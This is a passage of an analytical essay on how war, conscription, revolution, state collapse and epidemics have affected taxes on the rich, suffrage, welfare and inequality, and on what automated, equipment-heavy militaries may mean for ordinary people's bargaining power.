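In Scheve and Stasavage's account, reformers won because they had a better argument. As evidence, they classified speeches about income tax in the British Parliament in 1909 and from 1914 to 1918. Under 6% of arguments about fairness were compensatory before the war, and 62% were during it. But Hemel points out that their category includes three claims: that the poor were fighting, that the rich were profiting, and that taxes on goods fell on the poor. Without a count of each, nobody can tell how much of the increase came from military service.

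Hemel suggests that taxes on the rich may have resulted from a bargain that speeches presented as a matter of fairness. The state needed young, able-bodied soldiers, so ordinary people could demand more in return for serving. He does not think the evidence settles whether fairness or bargaining power was the cause. In both accounts, taxes on the rich depend on the need for soldiers, so automated warfare would weaken the case for them. If fairness was the cause, a good argument about something other than war could have the same effect, but if bargaining power was the cause, ordinary people would need to have something else that the state cannot do without.

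Neither account explains why taxes stayed so high for so long. The American top rate remained above 90% for more than a decade after the Korean War ended, then fell to 70% as the United States sent more troops to Vietnam. Scheve and Stasavage's estimates imply that the effect of a war fades. In the version that includes past tax rates, 79% of an increase remains after each five-year interval, so a rise of 14.9 points shrinks to about 5.8 after twenty years. They argue that high taxes became the new normal and that, over time, supporters could no longer use the war to justify them. Hemel finds this explanation plausible but unproven.

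The war in Ukraine fits this pattern badly and shows that a mass war does not automatically produce steeply progressive taxes. By early 2025 Ukraine, which holds competitive elections in peacetime, had about 900,000 people in its forces, well over 2% of its population. When it needed more money in December 2024, it raised its flat military levy on personal incomes from 1.5% to 5%. Russia, which is not a democracy and has relied mostly on well-paid volunteers, introduced a more progressive income tax in 2025, with a top rate of 22%. Ukraine has suspended elections under martial law and depends on foreign aid, which may have weakened the pressure for a conscription of wealth.

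### The vote

Rulers can also grant political rights in return for service. In *Forged Through Fire* (2016), the political scientists John Ferejohn and Frances McCall Rosenbluth argue that democracy grew where states faced dangerous enemies and could defeat them only with large numbers of willing citizens. Gunpowder made infantry more important but did not bring democracy at once, because kings could hire soldiers with money from landowners, whose property they agreed to protect in return. Industrial war later made the labouring classes indispensable, so rulers had to bargain with them too.

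Some laws passed during the First World War explicitly tied the vote to war service. Britain's Representation of the People Act of 1918 gave the vote to nearly all men over 21, to men of 19 who had served in the war, and to many women over 30. It took the vote from conscientious objectors for five years. Canada's Wartime Elections Act of 1917 gave the vote to the female relatives of soldiers overseas and took it from many immigrants from enemy countries. The government that passed it was about to fight an election over conscription, so it was choosing voters likely to support it as well as rewarding service.

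Military service is neither necessary nor sufficient for the vote. New Zealand gave women the vote in 1893 and Australia did so in 1902, when neither country had a mass army. France adopted universal male suffrage in 1848 after a revolution, and fear of revolt is the main alternative to military service as an explanation for other extensions of the vote. Swiss men served in a conscript army for generations, yet Swiss women could not vote in national elections until 1971. Sweden partly supports a link between service and the vote. Its suffrage campaigners demanded "one man, one vote, one rifle" after the state introduced general conscription in 1901, and most men got the vote in 1909, although the country was at peace.

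The vote, when granted in return for service, affected inequality more slowly than taxes did. Universal male suffrage did not raise top tax rates by itself, but it may explain why mobilisation raised them more in democracies. It has also lasted longer. Parliaments cut taxes on the rich within a few decades of the wars, while hardly any established democracy has taken the vote back from the descendants of its soldiers. Ferejohn and Rosenbluth worry that if drones mean politicians no longer need citizens to fight, politicians will have less reason to listen to them, even if everyone can still vote.

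### Welfare and schools

Richard Titmuss, a British scholar of social policy, made the best-known argument for a link between warfare and welfare in a 1955 lecture, "War and Social Policy". Using Andreski's theory, he argued that if a government needs the cooperation of the masses to win, "the pyramid of social stratification must be flattened". He said the state's interest in its people had widened over time, from getting enough recruits, to getting healthy recruits, to raising healthy children who could serve later, and finally to keeping civilians working under attack. In Britain, the poor health of many volunteers for the Boer War led to an official inquiry in 1904. In 1906 Parliament allowed local authorities to provide school meals, and in 1907 it required medical inspections of schoolchildren.

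In *Mass Warfare and the Welfare State* (2017), Herbert Obinger and Klaus Petersen separate the effects of preparing for war, fighting it and dealing with its aftermath. Preparation makes the health of future soldiers a public concern. During the war, the state supports soldiers' families, tries to keep workers loyal, introduces new taxes and hires new officials. Afterwards, it has to look after widows, orphans, disabled veterans and people who have lost their homes. Much of this would happen even if welfare were not offered in return for service. If bombing leaves a million people homeless, for example, the government has to house them whether or not they fought.

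Obinger and Carina Schmitt also ranked countries by how severely the Second World War affected them, based on the war's location, its length and the number of victims. Germany ranked first, followed by Austria and Japan, and the United States came last. They found that more severely affected countries spent more on social programmes after the war. Because the index measures suffering rather than military service, this supports a link between war and welfare but doesn't show that soldiers' bargaining power caused the higher spending.

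Their result also contrasts with Haffert's. The ruined countries spent more on welfare but raised top tax rates less, which is possible if ordinary workers paid for much of the welfare through social insurance. Social insurance makes workers more secure and moves money from the healthy to the sick and from the young to the old, but it takes less from large fortunes than a steep income tax would.

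Welfare states also have peaceful origins. Germany began compulsory health insurance in 1883, when it was at peace, largely to draw workers away from socialism. The US federal government spent more than a quarter of its budget on pensions between 1880 and 1910, mostly for Union veterans of the Civil War and their families. The programme faded as the veterans died, and it did not grow into a welfare state for everybody. Payments tied to service may therefore reach many people for a while without changing what other citizens can expect.

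*Nation-Building, Nationalism, and Wars* (Alberto Alesina, Bryony Reich and Alessandro Riboni, 2017) makes a parallel argument about public goods. Mercenaries fight for pay, but conscripts fight hard only if they would lose something by defeat. When armies grew, elites therefore took less for themselves, spent more on things ordinary people valued, and used schools and a common language to make people feel part of the nation. Suppose a peasant gets services worth 100 from the existing state and expects 80 from a conqueror. Defeat would leave the peasant 20 worse off. The government can double that expected loss by raising the value of its services to 120, or by persuading the peasant that the conqueror would provide only 60. Either method makes the peasant fight harder, but only better services make the peasant better off.

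France after 1871 seems to have used both methods. It rejected an income tax, then made primary schooling free in 1881 and compulsory in 1882, partly because many people blamed the defeat on Prussia's better schools. The schools taught children reading, patriotism and the loss of Alsace and Lorraine. Employers also needed literate workers, so a state without a mass army would still have some reason to provide schools, as long as its economy needed them.

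### The forecast

Scheve and Stasavage do not expect war to raise taxes on the rich as it did in the twentieth century. They write that precision weapons and drones have made mass armies unnecessary, and perhaps undesirable, and Scheve told Stanford News that future wars are more likely to involve "drones and professional soldiers". They think that without conscription, debates about taxing the rich will return to the old dispute between equal treatment and ability to pay, which rarely changed tax rates much. Only a minority of Americans in their surveys supported a much more progressive tax schedule. Hemel cites a 2015 Gallup poll in which 52% favoured "heavy taxes on the rich" to reduce inequality, but people can support that general idea and still reject a particular set of rates.

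They think the most promising modest reform is to remove privileges that let the very rich pay lower tax rates than other rich people. In 2011, Americans earning over $10 million paid an average of 20.5% of their income in federal income tax, while those earning $1.5 million to $2 million paid 25.2%. Charging the richest group the higher rate would have raised about $15 billion, less than half of 1% of the federal budget. They think reform on the scale of the twentieth century's would require another massive political or economic shock, or a convincing case that government policy is heavily biased towards the rich.

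Their forecast is firmest about the part of the argument that depends on conscription. The other part, that owners of capital should not grow rich from a war, could survive automation. A government that bought machines instead of drafting soldiers would pay more of its war budget to the companies that make the machines. But the demand to tax those companies' profits would come from taxpayers, who, unlike conscripts, can't put pressure on the government by refusing to fight.

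## Revolution, state collapse and the fear of revolt

People who cannot bargain with a government by refusing to fight for it can still threaten to overthrow it. Premise 2 includes that threat. Successful revolutionaries can take everything the rich own, and fear of revolution may have led governments to extend the vote and create parts of the welfare state in countries where no revolution happened.

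### Which revolutions count

Scheidel counts only transformative revolutions, in which a new government takes property from the rich on a large scale and reorganises the economy. Most violent changes of government leave property alone. In a coup, a small group, usually of army officers, takes over the state, often to protect the rich. The coups in Guatemala in 1954 and Brazil in 1964 removed governments that had begun or promised to redistribute land. In *A Theory of Political Transitions*, the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argue that democracy gives the elite a motive for a coup by redistributing more than the regime it replaced. Very unequal countries may therefore swing between democracy and dictatorship.

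A failed revolt usually leaves the old owners in place, though it can still change policy. In Finland in 1918, the left-wing Reds lost a civil war that killed more than 1% of the population. The victors nevertheless extended the vote and redistributed land, and inequality then fell most in districts where a famine in the 1860s had concentrated land ownership.

### Russia

In *From Soviets to Oligarchs*, Novokmet, Piketty and Zucman (2017) combined household surveys, tax records, national accounts and billionaire lists to estimate Russian inequality from 1905 to 2016.

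| Share of national income | 1905 | Soviet period | Since the mid-1990s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Richest 10% | 45–50% | 20–25% | 45–50% |
| Richest 1% | just under 20% | 4–5% | 16–26% |

The Soviet government abolished nearly all private ownership of capital, which ended large incomes from property, and it also narrowed pay gaps. Inequality fell most sharply between 1905 and 1925. Income gaps then widened somewhat under Stalin, narrowed again from 1956 to 1980, and began to grow in the 1980s. Income shares do not measure much of what the revolution did to people, such as the famine of 1932–33, which killed millions and which Stalin's seizure of peasant farms helped cause.

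The figures for 1905 are weak because they come from officials' forecasts for an income tax that the tsar's government had not yet introduced. Novokmet and colleagues suspect that the officials underestimated the highest incomes, as French officials had done in similar forecasts. The economic historians Peter Lindert and Steven Nafziger, by contrast, think the 1905 estimate may be too high. For the Soviet period, an income share of 4–5% means the average member of the richest 1% received four or five times the average income. That ratio omits the special shops and holiday homes open to senior officials, whose real advantage was larger, though probably smaller than that of the rich before or after communism.

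When markets returned, inequality rose back to its old level within about five years. The richest 10% received less than 25% of income in 1990–91 and more than 45% in 1996, while the share of the poorest half fell from about 30% to less than 10%. Prices rose nearly 5,000-fold over those years, and pensions and low wages did not keep up. The government also privatised state companies rapidly, and much of their value went to a small group of owners. By 2015, rich Russians held wealth abroad equal to about 85% of national income, roughly as much as the financial wealth of all households inside Russia. The poorest half's share of income had recovered only to about 18%.

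Inequality rose less in Eastern Europe, partly because foreigners own many large companies in the Czech Republic, Poland and Hungary, so some of the highest profits go to people whom national statistics do not count. It also rose less in China, which privatised gradually. The end of communism made all these countries less equal, but by how much seems to have depended on policy.

### China

The Chinese Communists redistributed land in the late 1940s and early 1950s, often with lethal violence against landlords. *Persistence Despite Revolutions* (Alesina, Seror and colleagues, 2020) measures the result using digitised county records. Before the revolution, landlords and rich peasants, roughly the top tenth of rural society, owned six times as much land per household as everyone else. Afterwards they owned no more land than poor peasants did, and the average Gini for land within a county fell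 from 0.5 to less than 0.1. From 1954 the government pooled farms into collectives, so nobody could rebuild an estate.

The Cultural Revolution of 1966–76 then attacked the elite's advantage in schooling. The government closed secondary schools and universities for years, and kept out applicants from elite families when they reopened. The children of the old elite ended up with slightly less schooling than other people of their generation.

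By 2010, however, the grandchildren of the old rural elite earned 16% more than others and had 11% more years of schooling. Alesina and colleagues cite Guangyu Huang, whose grandfather lost his land in the revolution and whose father extracted persimmon oil for a living. Huang collected rubbish as a child, founded an electronics retailer in 1987 and became one of the richest men in mainland China.

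Hidden wealth is an unlikely explanation, since collectivisation followed the confiscations, and the old elite was more likely than other families to go hungry in the famine of 1959–61. Alesina and colleagues point instead to what families passed on at home. The old elite's grandchildren scored higher on reading tests than other people with the same schooling, worked longer hours, and more often said that effort leads to success. These differences were much stronger among people who lived with their parents, and absent among those whose parents had died early. The old elite also recovered more in counties with strong clans, the kin networks that organise much of village life.

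About 14.5% of these grandchildren were in the top tenth of earners, compared with the 10% expected if ancestry made no difference. The figure is 14.1% in the United States and 10.1% in Taiwan, though these are extrapolations from only two generations. An advantage of 16% is also small beside a sixfold difference in land. The study shows that the revolution failed to reorder families permanently, which is a separate matter from the gap between rich and poor. Inequality could have stayed very low with the old families slightly ahead, or risen very high with new families at the top.

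Inequality in China rose after the market reforms that began in 1978. Piketty, Li Yang and Zucman estimate that the richest 10% received 27% of Chinese income in 1978 and 41% in 2015. Novokmet and colleagues report that private wealth in China grew from about 100% of national income in 1980 to 500% in 2015. A government can use force to keep inequality low for decades, but in both Russia and China it stayed low only as long as the government prevented private ownership of businesses and land.

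### France after 1789

The French Revolution was violent, but it redistributed much less. It abolished feudal dues and the tithe, a church tax on harvests, and confiscated the land of the Church and of nobles who had fled. It also required parents to divide most of their property equally among their children. Christian Morrisson and Wayne Snyder estimate that the richest tenth received about half of French income in the 1780s and several percentage points less by around 1830.

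The government auctioned the confiscated land to raise money, and bidders needed cash or credit. A 2021 study by Theresa Finley, Raphaël Franck and Noel Johnson found that districts where the state had sold more Church land had more unequal landholding and more productive farms in the mid-nineteenth century. Piketty's estimates also show no lasting fall in wealth inequality. The richest 1% owned 45–50% of private wealth in the first decade of the nineteenth century and about 60% a century later. Many peasants gained from the end of the dues and the tithe, which had been a real burden. But the rich could still get richer after privileges ended and land went to the highest bidder.

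### State collapse

A state protects the property of the rich, enforces the rents tenants owe them, and pays many of them salaries. Scheidel told Stanford News that everybody is worse off when a state falls apart, "but the rich have more to lose".

State collapse can lower the Gini without helping anyone. A society's average income limits how high its Gini can go, and this limit is called the inequality possibility frontier. If a collapse cuts average income from 2 times subsistence to 1.4 times, the maximum Gini falls from about 0.50 to about 0.29. If the elite had been taking the whole surplus, the peasants live at subsistence both before and after the collapse, and the elite bear the whole loss.

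The fall of the western Roman Empire in the fifth century is the best-known example. The historian Olympiodorus reported that the richest senatorial families received 4,000 pounds of gold a year from their estates, plus produce worth a third as much. The estates were spread across Italy, North Africa and other provinces, so a family lost much of its income when separate kingdoms took over the provinces. For centuries afterwards, no western aristocrat was nearly as rich. Nobody can calculate a reliable Gini for the period, so historians infer the change from smaller houses, cheaper goods and the disappearance of great fortunes from written sources. A plague that reached the Mediterranean in 541 also makes it hard to isolate the effect of the collapse.

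Somalia is a modern case, but the data are poor. Its central government fell in 1991, and a 2002 survey by the World Bank and the United Nations suggested that incomes were less unequal than in some neighbouring countries. No comparable survey exists from before 1991, so nobody knows whether inequality fell. A fall is plausible because the dictatorship of Siad Barre had enriched its allies at the expense of most Somalis.

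The breakup of the Soviet Union in the same year had the opposite effect. The effect of a collapse depends on whether the state was protecting large private fortunes or preventing them. When a state that prevented them falls, the people best placed to seize its assets can become very rich.

### Epidemics

The Black Death of 1347–52 killed perhaps a third to a half of Europe's population and left land and buildings undamaged. Workers became scarce and could demand more. Governments resisted, and England passed a law in 1351 to hold wages at their earlier level, but wages rose anyway. Using Italian property tax records, the economic historian Guido Alfani finds that the richest 10% lost control of 15–20% of all wealth. Later plagues did not have the same effect. The plague of 1629–31 killed about a third of northern Italy's population, yet wealth inequality there fell little or not at all.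 Alfani argues that rich families had adapted. After the Black Death, heirs divided many large estates and sold parts of them, but by the seventeenth century families were using legal arrangements to pass an estate whole to one heir. An epidemic therefore reduces inequality only if survivors can turn their scarcity into higher pay or cheaper land. Machines that could replace the workers who died would also weaken the survivors' bargaining power.

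### How a threat can work without a revolt

A ruling elite that expects a revolution may give up some of its income to prevent one. *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2000) uses this idea to explain why elites let poorer people vote even though they expected those voters to tax them.

A simplified version of their model needs three numbers. The rich hold a share θ of national income, so the poor hold 1 − θ. A revolt destroys a share μ of income, and if it succeeds, the poor divide whatever is left. It succeeds with probability p, and the poor get nothing if it fails. They do better by revolting if

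p(1 − μ) > 1 − θ.

Acemoglu and Robinson assume that revolts always succeed. With p = 1, the condition becomes θ > μ, so a revolt is worthwhile if the rich hold a larger share of income than the revolt would destroy.

Suppose the rich hold 60% of income (θ = 0.6) and a revolt would destroy 40% (μ = 0.4). If the revolt is certain to succeed, the poor would end up with 60% of the old national income instead of 40%, so the rich must give them 20% of national income to make peace equally attractive. If the chance of success is 0.8, the poor can expect 0.8 × 60% = 48%, so a transfer of 8% is enough. If the chance is two-thirds or lower, they can expect at most the 40% they already have, so the rich need not give up anything.

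The size of the concession also depends on how unequal the society is.

| Chance of success | What the poor can expect from revolt | Concession if the rich hold 50% | If they hold 60% | If they hold 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 60% | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| 90% | 54% | 4% | 14% | 24% |
| 80% | 48% | 0 | 8% | 18% |
| 67% | 40% | 0 | 0 | 10% |
| 50% | 30% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The rich have a reason to pay for repression because even a small fall in a revolt's chance of success can save them a lot of money. In the middle case, if spending 7% of national income on loyal troops cut that chance from 100% to 60%, the rich would still come out ahead by 13% of national income. The punishment for failure also matters. If failed rebels kept half of their former income instead of losing everything, a revolt would be worthwhile at a chance of success above 50% rather than 67%.

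A revolt's chance of success, p, has often depended on ordinary soldiers. In February 1917, troops in Petrograd refused to keep shooting at demonstrators and joined them, and the tsar abdicated within days. Machines that would not refuse orders to put down revolts would lower p, and in this model they could reduce concessions to zero without any fighting.

### Why the elite might give away the vote

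A transfer would be cheaper for the elite than democracy, because the elite can stop paying when the danger of revolt passes. Acemoglu and Robinson argue that this is why transfers often fail. The poor know that the elite will have no reason to keep its promise once the poor can no longer revolt, whereas a right to vote lets them set taxes themselves in later years.

Revolutionary moments are usually short because each person is tempted to stay at home and let others take the risk. Rebel movements can overcome this by rewarding those who join. In Vietnam, according to the political scientist Samuel Popkin, the communist-led Viet Minh gave land to peasants who cooperated, although its leaders preferred collective farms. Most movements cannot keep people mobilised for long. Recessions make it easier, since people with no work have less to lose.

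In the example above, suppose a revolt would be certain to succeed in some years and impossible in the rest, and that the poor care equally about all future years. The poor will then accept peace only if transfers average 20% of national income a year. If the threat returns every other year, the rich can pay 40% in each dangerous year. If it returns every fourth year, they would have to pay 80%, but they have only 60%. Temporary payments then cannot prevent a revolt, so the rich have to give up some of their power.

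This leads to the surprising prediction that an elite is less likely to grant democracy where the poor are well organised. The threat of revolt returns so often there that the poor can trust the elite to keep paying them. Acemoglu and Robinson think this explains why Germany, which had the largest socialist party in Europe, got social insurance in the 1880s but full democracy only after the First World War, while Britain and France extended the vote earlier. They corrected the paper in 2018, but the arithmetic here does not depend on the correction.

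Paul Castañeda Dower and colleagues tested the prediction on Russia, where the tsar created elected district assemblies in 1864. Their 2018 study found that peasants received fewer seats in districts where they had rebelled more often in the preceding years. Few other theories of reform would predict this.

### Did fear win the vote?

Some reformers said openly that they feared revolution. Earl Grey, the British prime minister who introduced the reform bill of 1831, opposed universal suffrage and told Parliament that his principle was "to prevent the necessity of revolution". In 1848, revolutions in France and parts of Germany preceded democratic reforms in Denmark, Luxembourg, Belgium and the Netherlands, according to Democratic Audit's *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation*. In Sweden, conservatives who had blocked full democracy gave way in November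 1918, amid mass protests and just after the German monarchy fell.

A politician may exaggerate a threat to win votes for a bill, so statistical evidence is useful too. In *Democratization Under the Threat of Revolution*, Aidt and Franck (2015) studied the Swing riots of 1830–31, in which English farm labourers revolted across much of the countryside. Most of the riots took place between two general elections, the second of which, in 1831, was in effect a referendum on Grey's bill. They mapped 2,818 riots and counted those within 10 kilometres of each of the 244 English constituencies.

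Constituencies with more riots nearby swung further towards pro-reform candidates. In the simplest estimates, the riots account for about half of the reformers' gain. Rioters might have been more active in places that were already turning towards reform. To allow for this, Aidt and Franck also estimated the effect using each constituency's travel time from Sevenoaks, because the riots began near there and spread along the roads. This and another method gave effects two to five times as large. Taken literally, the largest would explain more than twice the actual gain, so the simplest estimates are probably the safest. Riots nearby did not predict the result of the 1830 election, held before most of them broke out, which makes it less likely that constituencies with more riots nearby already differed from the rest.

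In *Workers of the World, Unite!*, Aidt and Jensen (2011) used revolutions in neighbouring countries to measure the threat that European governments faced from 1820 to 1938. Revolutions abroad are less likely than unrest at home to result from a government's own plans for reform. They found strong evidence that these revolutions led to wider suffrage, and some evidence that war did too. Naked Capitalism's *Democracy and the Threat of Revolution* (2015) reports that riots caused by drought in Africa raised the chance of democratic change by 16.7 percentage points.

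Fear was one of several causes of reform, even in 1832. Aidt and Franck (2019), in *What Motivates an Oligarchic Elite to Democratize?*, examined how each member of the House of Commons voted in a crucial vote on the reform bill in March 1831. They found that peaceful campaigning and mass support for reform played an important part. Some members also expected their counties to gain seats. Violent unrest in towns had some influence. The bill passed that vote by 302 to 301, so any of these could have been decisive.

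The 1832 Act also fits the model badly in one respect. It roughly doubled the electorate, from 2–3% of the English population to 4–6%, but the labourers who had rioted did not get the vote. In the model, extending the vote works as a promise only if the poor become a majority of voters. Acemoglu and Robinson suggest adding a middle class to the model to explain gradual reform. In that case, the elite may have extended the vote to win over the people who could have led a revolution, rather than those who would have done most of the fighting.

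Historians have proposed other motives for later reforms, including party rivalry. The Conservative leader Benjamin Disraeli pushed through the 1867 reform after defeating a less generous Liberal bill. Acemoglu and Robinson reply that the reform added far more voters in the towns, where the Conservatives were weak, than in the counties, and that the party lost the next election. They think that after the 1866 riots in London's Hyde Park, both parties regarded reform as inevitable and competed over its terms. Alessandro Lizzeri and Nicola Persico argue that many in the elite wanted a larger electorate because politicians with more voters to please would spend less on favours for a few and more on public goods such as clean water and sewers.

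The threat of revolution doesn't explain women's suffrage. British suffragettes bombed railway stations and cut telegraph lines, but they could not have overthrown the state, and Acemoglu and Robinson attribute their success mainly to changing values. They describe the American evidence as more mixed.

### Did fear reduce inequality?

Acemoglu and Robinson also claim that democracy reduced inequality. They cite a British series in which the Gini rises from 0.400 in 1823 to 0.627 in 1871, then falls to 0.443 by 1901, after the voting reforms of 1867 and 1884. Taxes grew from 8% of national product in 1867 to 19% in 1927, and the government made elementary schooling free in 1891. If this is right, inequality in Britain fell sharply without a violent shock, which would count against premise 1 but support the part of premise 2 about fear.

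The series is doubtful, however. The economic historian Charles Feinstein examined the pay data behind it in 1988 and found no good evidence of so large a rise and fall. The richest 1% still owned about 70% of British private wealth around 1910, a quarter of a century after most men had gained the vote. In France, the income share of the richest 10% fell only from around 50% in 1870 to 45% in 1890, and then to 36% by 1929, after a world war. Swedish inequality fell rapidly only after the 1920s. Scheve and Stasavage found that universal male suffrage did not by itself raise top tax rates. The vote may have changed schooling and labour law fairly soon, but there is little evidence that it took much from the rich before 1914.

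The Russian Revolution gave Western elites something more definite to fear. In *Reforming to Survive* (2022), Magnus Rasmussen and Carl Henrik Knutsen measured the threat in each country partly by whether its labour movement was represented at the 1919 founding meeting of the Comintern, the Soviet-led organisation of communist parties. They found that governments facing a greater threat shortened working hours and expanded social benefits more, and that some of the differences lasted for decades. This is better evidence than the timing of reforms alone, because it compares countries in the same years after the same war.

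Communism abroad may have had similar effects in Asia, where South Korea and Taiwan redistributed land while Mao's forces were winning or had just won in China. Acemoglu and Robinson also cite Indonesia, reporting that its Gini fell from 0.41 in the 1970s to 0.30 in the 1980s after reforms prompted by communist strength in the countryside. But the Indonesian army had killed hundreds of thousands of suspected communists in 1965–66 and destroyed the Communist Party. Either the generals still feared a revolt years later, or they had other reasons to spend money on villages, such as keeping rice cheap and winning support for the regime.

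Inequality in Britain and the United States had already been rising for about a decade when the Soviet Union fell in 1991, which counts against the idea that fear of communism was the main thing holding inequality down in the West. The loss of that fear may have helped the rise continue, but it cannot have started it unless the rich had stopped worrying about revolution well before communism collapsed.

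## High-technology armed forces and inequality since 1970

While inequality in the United States and Britain was rising in the late twentieth century, rich countries were replacing soldiers with equipment, partly because guided weapons had made massed infantry less useful. The United States ended the draft in 1973. Its active-duty force fell from about 3.1 million people in 1970 to 1.4 million in 2000, although its population grew by more than a third. This shift predates modern AI and is the nearest precedent for automated warfare.

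If large armies held inequality down in peacetime, inequality should have risen as they shrank. The timing roughly fits the United States but not Britain. Britain stopped calling up conscripts in 1960, yet the income share of its richest 1% kept falling until the late 1970s, when the top tax rate on earnings was 83%. France phased out conscription between 1997 and 2001 without a rise in inequality like the American one.

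### Spending per soldier

Sociologists have looked for the effect across many more countries. Kentor and Kick (2008), in *Bringing the Military Back In*, proposed measuring how far a military relies on equipment by dividing its budget by the number of people in its armed forces. Suppose two countries each spend $3 billion a year, but one has 300,000 soldiers and the other has 30,000. The first spends $10,000 per soldier and the second spends $100,000, but the first provides ten times as many jobs.

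Military jobs matter most to people with little schooling. An army that needs many recruits gives them pay, food, housing and training, and takes people whom other employers turn away. Kentor and Kick cite evidence that American soldiers in the early 1980s earned more than comparable civilians, and that veterans were more likely to have jobs afterwards. An army built around advanced equipment hires fewer people and prefers those with more education.

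In *The "new" military and income inequality*, Kentor, Jorgenson and Kick (2012) studied 82 countries between 1970 and 2000 and found higher income inequality in those that spent more per soldier, after allowing for other differences. Neither total military spending as a share of the economy nor the share of people who served had a significant effect, although Andreski's theory predicts lower inequality where more people serve. But few of these countries fought a mass-mobilisation war in those years, so the result applies mainly to peacetime armies.

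Spending per soldier is also an imperfect measure of equipment, because it includes pay. A country that replaces badly paid conscripts with well-paid volunteers will spend more per soldier even if it buys no new weapons. Those higher wages may go to people from poor families.

The decline in military employment also seems too small to explain much of the rise in American inequality. The armed forces employed the equivalent of almost 4% of the civilian labour force in 1970 and 1% in 2000. Losing those jobs could harm young men with few alternatives, but it could hardly have changed incomes much across the whole population, and it does not explain why the richest 1% pulled so far ahead.

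### Why the correlations do not settle the cause

*Military Expenditures and Income Inequality among a Panel of OECD Countries* (Graham and Mueller, 2019) covers 33 mostly rich countries after the Cold War and finds that those with bigger military budgets relative to their economies were more unequal. In one comparison, ten countries spent more than the average. Averaging the Gini estimates the paper used for 1989–2007 gives these results.

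| Countries | Average Gini |
|---|---|
| All ten high spenders | 0.405 |
| Chile, Greece, Israel and Turkey | 0.456 |
| France, Norway, Portugal, South Korea, the UK and the US | 0.371 |
| The other 23 countries | 0.358 |

Greece, Turkey, Israel and Chile account for most of the gap. Greece and Turkey armed against each other, Israel faced hostile neighbours, and Chile's army ruled the country until 1990. Their reasons for heavy military spending had little to do with its effect on wages. Greece, Israel and Turkey also kept conscription throughout, so they are poor examples of countries that replaced soldiers with machines.

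Graham and Mueller also controlled for economic growth, union membership, social spending and other factors. In one set of estimates, spending an extra 1% of GDP on the military was associated with a Gini about 0.005 higher. Doubling a military budget from 2% to 4% of GDP would then raise the Gini by about 0.011, less than a third of the gap between Norway and the United States. Another method gave an estimate almost six times as large, but Graham and Mueller warn that models of that type are very sensitive to the researcher's choices. Their result also doesn't confirm the one from the 82 countries, because they measured military spending as a share of GDP, which Kentor and colleagues had found made no significant difference to inequality.

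Peltier (2025) reviewed the research in *The Relationship between Military Spending & Inequality* and concluded that most of the evidence links higher military spending to greater inequality. Of the eight studies in her tables that test the effect on income or pay, six found that military spending widened the gaps. The other two, one on fourteen NATO countries and one on Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa, found that it narrowed them. She suggests that spending narrows gaps when it creates many jobs for low-skilled workers, and widens them when it goes to contractors with highly paid staff. In 2018, mechanical engineers at Lockheed Martin, the largest American arms company, earned $125,000 on average, compared with $87,370 for mechanical engineers generally.

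More recent European evidence goes against her conclusion. Česnuitytė, in *Military expenditure and income inequality in European NATO Member States*, found that in 19 countries between 2011 and 2022, inequality tended to fall when military spending rose.

Peltier's tables also leave out a study that found no effect. In *Military Spending and Inequality*, Lin and Ali (2009) tested whether past military spending helps predict changes in inequality once past changes in inequality are known, using data on 58 countries from 1987 to 1999. Economists call this Granger causality, but it tests only prediction and can miss a real cause or suggest a false one. They found no such link in either direction, in rich or poorer countries.

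Lin and Ali also showed that a common method in this field, comparing the level of military spending with the level of inequality, can produce false links. Their measures of inequality tended to drift over time instead of returning to a stable average, and two drifting series often appear related when neither affects the other. Spending per soldier rose in many countries after 1970 because weapons became more expensive, and inequality rose in many of the same countries as unions weakened and governments cut top tax rates. The two levels would be correlated even if weapons had no effect on wages. Lin and Ali compared spending with the yearly change in inequality, which removes much of this problem.

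Inequality could also be a cause of military policy rather than a result of it. Governments of unequal countries may spend more on the military because they fear unrest. The political scientist Jonathan Caverley argues that voters in unequal democracies may also prefer expensive weapons to large armies.

### Why poorer voters might favour expensive weapons

Caverley argues in *Democratic Militarism* (2014) that the average voter will support more military spending and more wars as armies rely more on equipment, especially in unequal countries. His reasoning is that conscription puts many ordinary families at risk of losing a son, while taxes pay for aircraft and missiles, and richer people pay more tax.

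His argument centres on the voter with the median income. Suppose a country of a million households pays for a $600 million war with a flat-rate income tax, and the median household earns $40,000.

| Average household income | Tax rate needed | Cost to the median household |
|---|---|---|
| $40,000 | 1.5% | $600 |
| $60,000 | 1.0% | $400 |
| $80,000 | 0.75% | $300 |

Average income rises in this example only because the rich earn more. If winning the war is worth $350 to each household, it is worth $350 million to the country, far less than the war costs. The median voter should oppose the war in the first two cases but support it in the third, because richer people then pay most of the cost.

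France's war in Algeria illustrates the shift from relying on soldiers to relying on money. France had 180,000 soldiers there at the end of 1955 and spent $137 million on the war that year. By 1957 it had 450,000 soldiers there and was spending $1.1 billion a year, about three times as much per soldier. Many were conscripts, but exemptions spared much of the middle class, and professional troops and Algerian recruits did most of the dangerous work. In September 1957, 51% of French people called the war the country's most important problem, but only 9% said it was the most important problem for them and their families.

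Caverley's best evidence comes from opinion polls. In data from 37 democracies, people with lower incomes were more likely to support higher military spending. This difference in support was larger in more unequal countries, according to *Income Inequality and Democratic Militarism* (2013), a post on the political science blog The Monkey Cage about an earlier version of the research. Poorer people in the United States and Israel were also more willing to use military force. Israelis who thought their household spent less than average were much less willing to give up territory for peace.

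The polls are consistent with his theory, but they do not show that people support military spending because someone else will pay for it. Poorer people may instead support it because they expect the armed forces or an arms factory to give them a job, or because they are more religious or nationalist. The gap in support between poorer and richer people tended to be wider in more unequal countries, but the largest exception was the United States in 2006, which is a problem for a theory so often applied to American wars.

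Caverley also found that democracies with more equipment per soldier were more likely to use or threaten force to change the international situation in their favour, while non-democracies were not. But he acknowledges in the chapter *Analyses of arming and war* that he does not test all of the theory's predictions.

Critics question his account of the median voter. In *Roundtable, Volume VIII, No. 12* (Lake, Coyne and colleagues, 2016), a discussion of the book, the political scientist David Lake objects that median voters may gain less from the tax system than the theory assumes, because they pay sales and payroll taxes. He adds that studies of other kinds of public spending give little support to the idea that these voters use their votes to make the rich pay. Elizabeth Saunders argues that most voters pay little attention to foreign policy and take their views from politicians. She finds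 a weaker version of the theory more plausible, in which voters who bear few costs simply stop restraining their leaders.

Caverley replies that politicians pay attention to what the average voter will accept, even if that voter seldom thinks about war. He also says that he is explaining middle-class wars and that voters below the median matter little. That weakens his polling evidence, which compares richer and poorer people and does not directly show what the median voter wants.

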